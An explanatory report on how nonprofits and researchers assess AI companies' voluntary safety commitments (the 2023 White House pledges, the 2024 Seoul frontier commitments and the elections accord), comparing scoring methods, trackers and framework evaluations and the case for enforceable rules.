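# How civil society assesses AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and the push for enforceable rules

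## What have AI companies promised, and who checks?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, publish the test results and, in the extreme case, not build a model they cannot make safe. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments. No law required them, and companies face no stated penalty for breaking them. Civil society, which here means nonprofits, campaign groups and academic researchers, does much of the checking. Many of these groups and researchers also use their findings to argue for binding law.

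### Promises, policies and statutes

When AI companies make a promise to a government, several of them usually sign the same text. A company can't change that text on its own, but it can still ignore it.

A company's own safety policy is easier to change, because the company is its only author. METR, a research nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, keeps an archive of such policies. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The earliest dates from September 2023, and five appeared in 2026. Revising a policy isn't a fault in itself, since knowledge of the risks also changes, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept to its policy first has to specify which version they mean.

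In a statute, the legislature writes the duty and the state can punish a breach, but the wording can be close to that of a voluntary commitment. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies had already been writing and publishing such policies for two years, and the law added the duty to comply with them.

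Companies that break voluntary promises may still face legal action. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement terms in the 2023 pledges. But it noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has in the past treated broken public promises as deceptive. Presumably a promise would have to be specific enough to show that the company broke it, and many of the promises below are not.

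### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. test their models by having staff and outside experts attack them in search of dangerous behaviour (a practice called red-teaming), with attention to biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
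2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its proper uses and the results of safety tests;
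7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

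The September companies signed a slightly different text from the July ones. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, that would let a company that always trailed the leaders release models without having to report on any of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, instead covered any model stronger than the signatory's own best, which would include more of a smaller company's models. It also loosened the requirements a little by asking signatories to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

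Some of the eight are easy to check, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Others are almost impossible to check, such as the promise under the seventh heading to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The text's omissions matter as much as its vagueness. Soon after the July text appeared, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien reviewed it in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They pointed out that it required companies to run red-team tests but didn't tie the results to the decision to release. The watermarking promise left out written text, and there was no rule for deciding when to release a model's weights for anyone to download.

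The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The pledges have therefore outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which built on them and was rescinded by a later administration. In 2024 the White House also secured a separate set of voluntary commitments on combating image-based sexual abuse.

### Why promises came first, and what critics said

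In July the administration called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it described them as a bridge to government action. Pledges were quick to obtain, while Congress was still holding hearings and forums and an executive order was months away. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew for *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that officials wanted to look active, "but there's no teeth here". She suspected that a split Congress had left the White House with little else it could do.

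There were reasons beyond appearances to favor voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can cross borders where laws differ, though it also discusses their drawbacks. Some experts and smaller firms worried that costly rules would entrench OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023).

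Criticism came the same day. James Steyer, who runs the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, said history shows that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules, and EPIC (2023) called voluntary commitments "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, objected to the process. In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), she called it a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" and argued that a wider public debate would raise issues the companies would never volunteer. A researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation also criticized the commitments, using the word "toothless" in Tampa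 Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*.

Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write the test by which others would grade them. But in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, published ten days after the announcement, Nonnecke (2023) defended the pledges, while granting that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late.

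*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter item from that summer, observed that the companies may already have been doing most of what they promised. If so, a high score from later evaluators would be evidence of good conduct, but almost no evidence that the promise had changed it.

Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would lead to regulation or block it. People who expected the pledges to lead to law could forgive a lot of vagueness in a first draft, but those who expected the pledges to replace law saw that vagueness as the central problem.

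### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the governments of Britain and South Korea obtained a more demanding set of promises. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

Nine of the sixteen had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

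The full text, which the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has three outcomes:

- **Managing risk.** Companies will assess their models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them.
- **Accountability.** Companies will assign people, responsibilities and enough resources inside the firm to keep to those plans.
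- **Transparency.** Companies will publish how they are carrying all this out, unless publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They will also explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in checking them.

The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item by item. So Mistral and Samsung, which had not signed the White House commitments, made much the same promises.

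The Seoul commitments included a deadline and a pause commitment, both of which the White House text lacked. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Under the pause commitment, the companies promised that in the extreme case they would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

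That is a strong promise, but it depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul agreement but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

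### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, before any government asked for it. METR found nine common elements in twelve published frameworks, though not every framework has all nine. They are thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full ability, a timetable for those tests, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

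Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, worries that its models might help someone make a biological weapon.

- **Threshold:** a model is dangerous if it gives people with only an undergraduate degree in biology substantial help towards making a pathogen.
- **Test:** before each release, forty biology graduates plan a harmless but similar laboratory procedure. Half of them use the model and half use only the internet. If the group with the model gets twice as many steps right, the model has crossed the threshold.
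- **Required response:** Northlake holds back the model until its filters have survived two weeks of attack by outside experts, and it moves the weights to more secure servers. If the filters fail, Northlake cancels the release and stops developing the model.

Northlake chose every number in that rule, and the same model might have passed if the company had written "three times" instead of "twice". But an outsider could see the rule and ask for the result. Real frameworks are often less specific. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic's depends on whether it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results meet either threshold.

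### Who checks

The White House set up no system for monitoring its commitments. That left an opening for outsiders, who fall roughly into four groups.

Academic scorers turn a promise into a list of questions and grade every company on each. Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the wording of the pledge. The 16 companies they graded scored 53% on average. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have acted. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the sixth commitment. University posts and research grants typically support this kind of work, but the method has spread beyond universities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*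 (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, applies 65 criteria to each of twelve companies' frameworks.

Watchdog groups track companies' promises over time and record which ones have been kept. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, runs a tracker for the Seoul commitments. It publicised the tracker in February 2025, just after the deadline, through Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group accepts donations, but not from the companies it monitors or their leaders. In a funding application on Manifund, *The Midas Project*, the founder described starting with volunteers and less than $25,000, as the only full-time employee. METR's archive does some of the same work but does not grade companies, and METR warns readers that listing a policy is not endorsing it. METR also offers to help companies write their frameworks, so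 it is not fully independent of the documents it catalogues.

Some expert panels publish report cards that grade companies as a whole, including on matters that no pledge covers. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose stated aim is to make safety practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute is a donor-funded nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

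Campaign groups such as EPIC argue in public for binding rules. They issue statements, organise petitions and press legislators, and they depend largely on donations and grants. Some also publish ratings, as Common Sense Media does for films, games and AI products. Groups that run trackers sometimes campaign too. The Midas Project has co-led a petition against OpenAI and campaigned for a start-up to test its models for dangerous abilities. The people who keep its tracker therefore have a view about what should happen next, but that does not make the tracker wrong, and anyone can compare its entries with the published policies.

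None of these groups can compel a company to hand over a document. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, rates the accountability of voluntary commitments as "failing" because companies report on themselves and do not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. Evaluators can read what a company chooses to publish and send it questions. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to all nine companies before the 2026 report card, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply.

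## Did companies keep their promises to the White House and on elections?

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the companies' commitments to the White House. By their count, companies have published adequate evidence for slightly more than half of what they promised. MIT Technology Review had made a smaller check in July 2024, when it asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied, and the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

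### From eight promises to 30 questions

The White House never defined how much testing or research would be enough, so the researchers turned its commitments into the 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each commitment produced between two and seven. For example, one sentence about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children became four indicators. With 16 companies, the researchers had 480 scores to assign.

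Each indicator then needed a pass mark. To pass on "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show that it had the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. The researchers worked out many of these criteria during scoring, when they noticed that they disagreed. That is a sensible way to handle vague text, but it means they hadn't fixed those criteria in advance.

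The evidence came from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies. News stories, leaks and outside analyses did not count, which the researchers thought fairer, since each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They read the main documents for each company, used an AI search service to look for more, and checked the links by hand. Where a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. (They did not first establish whether each flagship was powerful enough to fall under the text that its maker had signed.)

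Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed about whether a company had kept its promise on 363 pairs, or 76%, and all four authors discussed the rest. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

A company scored zero on a promise if it published nothing about it, or if what it published had too little detail to prove that it had kept the promise. It usually received full marks for a promise that didn't apply to its products.

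The paper doesn't mention any stage at which companies could see draft scores, correct mistakes or point to documents the search had missed. But Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification, so companies can at least dispute scores afterwards.

### One promise, scored

The third commitment, on protecting model weights, shows how this worked in practice. The researchers drew three questions from it:

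1. Does the company keep its weights in "an appropriately secure environment"? It had to describe controls on the weights themselves, because general good practice in cloud security did not count.
2. Does it run a programme to detect insider threats, and does the programme cover its models or AI services?
3. Does it limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it? Limits on access to data or code did not count.

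Anthropic passed the first question because a post about security described two-party controls, which stop any one person from acting alone, and other measures aimed specifically at protecting weights. It passed the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It failed the third because the same policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored 67% on this commitment, and the two passes counted towards its total of 24 out of 30, or 80%.

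No company scored higher than that on model weight security, and most scored zero. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services, but neither had clearly stated that it used them on its own models. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%.

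Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract on the conference website, 54% in the abstract of the conference paper, and 53.3% in the paper's results. The last figure matches the score tables.

A company's overall score is simply its share of the 30 indicators. A commitment that happened to yield more indicators therefore counts for more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
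|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's large problems | 3 | 35% |

Public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the total score, and some of its points are very easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for describing what their models can do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google, but OpenAI would still be first and Apple last.

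The watermarking score is more inflated. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them all four points. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Across the whole study, about one point in seven was awarded for a promise that didn't apply to the company. Without those questions, the share of passes would be close to 50%.

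The same rule explains why the study's abstract and tables differ on its most quoted finding. According to the abstract, companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The tables show 23% and ten zeros. Palantir received full marks in the tables because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models, but the abstract counts it as a zero. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest, and gives 18%. The zeros for Meta and Stability AI are also less informative than they seem, because both companies let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so those weights needed protection only before release.

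The low score for rewarding outsiders has a different problem. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company had to do both to get 100%, although the promise required only one. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each did one and scored 50%. If one is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise and eight had no public evidence of keeping it. That is not a good record, but it is better than the average score of 34% suggests.

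Elsewhere the researchers were generous. They said they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. But no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, which didn't qualify because its description covered the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

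The standard for passing also seems to have varied between companies. Google passed on reporting a model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI failed because its document on o1 wasn't a comprehensive description, even though it discussed several safety problems. The written criterion asks only for limitations specific to the company's own models. One point makes little difference to OpenAI's score, but differences of a few points between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

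The larger gaps are more reliable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership was the main evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, but those two are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the 33-point gap must come from elsewhere. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September ones, at 69% against 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the promises. If so, the scores partly reflect differences between the companies that signed rather than the effect of signing.

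### What a zero means

A company that protects its weights well but doesn't say so publicly gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company might have good security reasons not to describe its defences, or might not be authorised to disclose what it has told a government.

They answer that companies made these promises in public, to a government that wanted to increase public trust, so it is reasonable to judge them on what the public can see. They add that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could presumably disclose as much without helping anyone steal them.

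This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't turn a zero into evidence of a broken promise. How much a zero suggests depends on the promise. Both careful and careless companies are likely to keep quiet about their defences against spies. Silence about a reward for reporting flaws is much more suspicious, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract many reports.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want commitments to fit the signatory. Asking a company that mostly doesn't build models to protect model weights makes little sense, and the 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Finally, they want the public to be able to check what companies have done. For example, companies could publish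 a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

Some companies already publish something similar. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit because they read the promise as a commitment to share things that were not already public.

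### The elections accord of 2024

When a company hasn't disclosed what it has done, researchers can also ask it directly. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies about a promise they had made on elections.

Twenty technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to 27. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that the companies had agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections. Recent scares had included fake audio of a leading Slovak candidate, which circulated two days before the vote, and an automated phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire to stay at home.

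The accord had eight commitments. Companies would develop ways to mark and trace AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive material on their platforms, and respond to it, for instance with labels. They would also share tools and good practice with each other, tell the public about their policies, work with civil society, and teach voters about AI-generated content.

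On the day of the signing, the advocacy group Free Press dismissed the accord in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), whose subtitle began "More Empty Promises". The Brennan Center gave the companies some praise but also called the promises "entirely unenforceable" and noted that the accord included no way to measure progress. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

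The Center published its own assessment a year after the signing, in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It drew on three occasions when companies could report what they had done:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to signatories asking for details. About 85% of the companies gave him some information.
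- In September 2024 the accord's website published progress updates. Fewer than half of the companies supplied one.
- In December 2024 the Center itself wrote to all 27, asking for the specific actions they had taken on each numbered commitment. Twelve answered.

Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. The reports companies sent covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments, averaged over the three rounds. One of the eight was to be open with the public, so a company that never reported arguably broke the accord just by not reporting.

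The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated every report on every commitment as met, partly met, or not met. To earn "met", a company had to describe specific actions and cover most of the examples in the accord's text. The Center was stricter where the accord used binding language than where it said only that a measure "might include" something. It excluded commitments that couldn't sensibly apply to a company, such as content policies for Arm, which designs processors.

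The Center rated Google's answers on educating voters higher when they were more detailed. In its September update, Google said it supported media literacy efforts but didn't name any, and the Center rated this as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google had described information panels about elections, support for a fact-checking fund and €25 million of spending, which the Center rated as "met". The Center kept each company's best rating from the three rounds, so Google's final rating was "met".

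Even on this generous basis, the Center's final rating for many commitments was only "partly met". X, the social media platform, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no particular mechanism. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative as evidence but did not describe any contribution to it. Anthropic addressed seven of the eight commitments in its letter to Warner but left out public education, so the Center marked it "not met".

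The Center concluded that companies had been able to gain goodwill by signing the accord without having to account for what they did afterward. It had not checked any of their claims, and often could not have, because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to audit. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* describes the conference's role as coordinating and supporting the signatories. For any future accord, the Center proposed that companies pay into a common fund for independent audits, with academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors. It also argued that even a better accord would not replace enforceable regulation.

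The Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of any major election in 2024. This doesn't settle whether companies kept their promises, because effective safeguards could explain it, but so could a weaker threat than people had feared.

### Reading the documents or asking the company

Both teams marked a promise as unmet if the company said nothing about it. In the Center's ratings, almost two-thirds of the "not met" marks went to companies that had submitted no report in that round. When a promise didn't apply to a company, the Center left it out, while Wang and colleagues mostly counted it as kept. The Center's rule is better because it doesn't give companies credit for promises that didn't apply to them.

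Both methods relied largely on companies' descriptions of themselves. The Center accepted letters and assumed they were honest, while Wang and colleagues insisted on public documents. Anthropic, for example, got its point for an insider risk programme because its policy mentioned one, although nobody outside the company had inspected the programme. The advantage of a public statement is that employees, rivals and regulators can see it and may contradict it.

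The Center learned things from companies that a search of public documents had missed. Its published ratings cover only the accord, but when it wrote to companies that had also signed the White House commitments, it asked about those too and released the replies. In the academic study, Inflection had scored zero out of three for protecting model weights. In January 2025, about two weeks after that study's cut-off, Inflection told the Center that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff who had passed extra background checks handle them. If Inflection had put that on its website a month earlier, it would probably have scored two out of three, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

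Asking companies about their promises didn't always help show whether they had kept them. In Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025) wrote at some length about security, including the encryption of customers' data, but never mentioned Amazon's own model weights. Google went through all eight White House commitments in order. As evidence that it had kept its promise to share information about risks, it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary.

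Inflection's letter may be entirely accurate. Checking it would require inspecting how the company stores its weights, and the White House commitments gave no outsider the right to do that.

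## Did companies deliver the safety frameworks promised in Seoul?

The Seoul commitments were easier to check than the White House ones because each signatory had promised a specific document by a specific date. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. But a company can leave promised content out of its framework, or publish a good one and then ignore it. Outsiders can read the frameworks, but they see very little of what companies do with them.

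### Who published a framework

An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted the same twelve in December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and Magic and Nvidia signed later.

Six signatories had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on the user's own device. METR included neither among the twelve, but a more generous count might reach thirteen or fourteen.

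A stricter count might have started at eleven, since xAI's framework was still marked as a draft in early 2025. The company issued a final version that August. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, may still publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, that the company had said it was developing a plan for existential risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments.

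### What METR found in them

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks records which of its nine common elements each one contains.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
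| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight | 12 | – |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | – |

The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements. Cohere's has four, and the missing five include thresholds and both kinds of halting condition, which were central to the Seoul promise. It deals instead with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. These are serious, but the signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", in the wording that AGORA reproduces. METR counts Cohere among the companies that published a framework, but it is much harder to argue that this is the framework Cohere promised.

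The table shows only whether an element was present in December 2025. The row on halting development is probably the least reliable now. In July 2026, according to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments.

### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project went further than METR by grading the companies. Its Seoul Tracker, launched on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit, covered the original sixteen signatories. According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It praised several frameworks,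 however, for addressing biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks down the tracker's results further: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. METR's list also has six original signatories without a framework. These are probably the same six companies that fell short, and probably the ones with an F. If so, METR and the Midas Project agree about which companies published frameworks but differ over what counts as enough. METR found all nine elements in Meta's framework, while the Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had fallen short.

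Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, announced the tracker on the forum LessWrong. "Don't take the grades too seriously," he wrote, describing them as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were as written and, where he had evidence, as implemented. That is a reasonable thing to grade, but a single letter combines the quality of a document with the conduct of a company, and a reader can't separate the two. The grades also judged more than whether a company had met the Seoul text, so six companies could meet the commitments in full even though none scored above a B-.

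The tracker also had mistakes at launch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Johnston that xAI did have a policy, contrary to the tracker, and that the Google DeepMind entry omitted a recent update. He added that xAI's policy had been hard to find, which also counts slightly against xAI. Nine days later, the press release still listed xAI among the companies that had missed some component, but a company can publish a draft policy and still miss a component.

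Johnston's written comments are more informative than the letters. He objected to two escape clauses. Meta promised strict security for its most dangerous models only as far as was "commercially practicable", which he read as a promise to do it if it suited Meta. Google said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfils a commitment at all, since he could recall nothing in the Seoul text that excused a company because its rivals were doing worse.

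Johnston had expected more. Supporters of safety frameworks often hope that companies will compete to look safest, or that they will try out different rules and legislators will copy the best. He saw little urgency, and he thought the frameworks differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Testing that impression takes a much finer instrument than a letter grade. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. All six of them worked at SaferAI. They took the criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and sorted them into four dimensions:

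- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, whether it searches for ones nobody has listed yet, and whether it has worked out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, what measurements would show that a model is approaching the limit, and how good the safeguards must then be.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, against theft, misuse and loss of control over the model, and the checks that they still work.
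- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the company tells outsiders.

Each dimension supplies a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it has nothing on the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. Substantial detail earns 75%, excellent and comprehensive detail 90%, and an exemplary treatment 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

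| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
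| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

These are scores for documents as they stood in 2025. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced the version that SaferAI read.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. This is less rigorous than the double scoring in the White House study, but SaferAI published its reasons for each score, with quotations, in more than 100,000 words. The totals in the study's appendix differ slightly from those in the main table (the appendix gives Anthropic 35%, for example), so a difference of a point or two between companies is not meaningful.

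G42's third place needs a separate caveat because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the researchers disclose. They may have been fair, but a framework written with SaferAI's help was likely to contain what SaferAI looks for.

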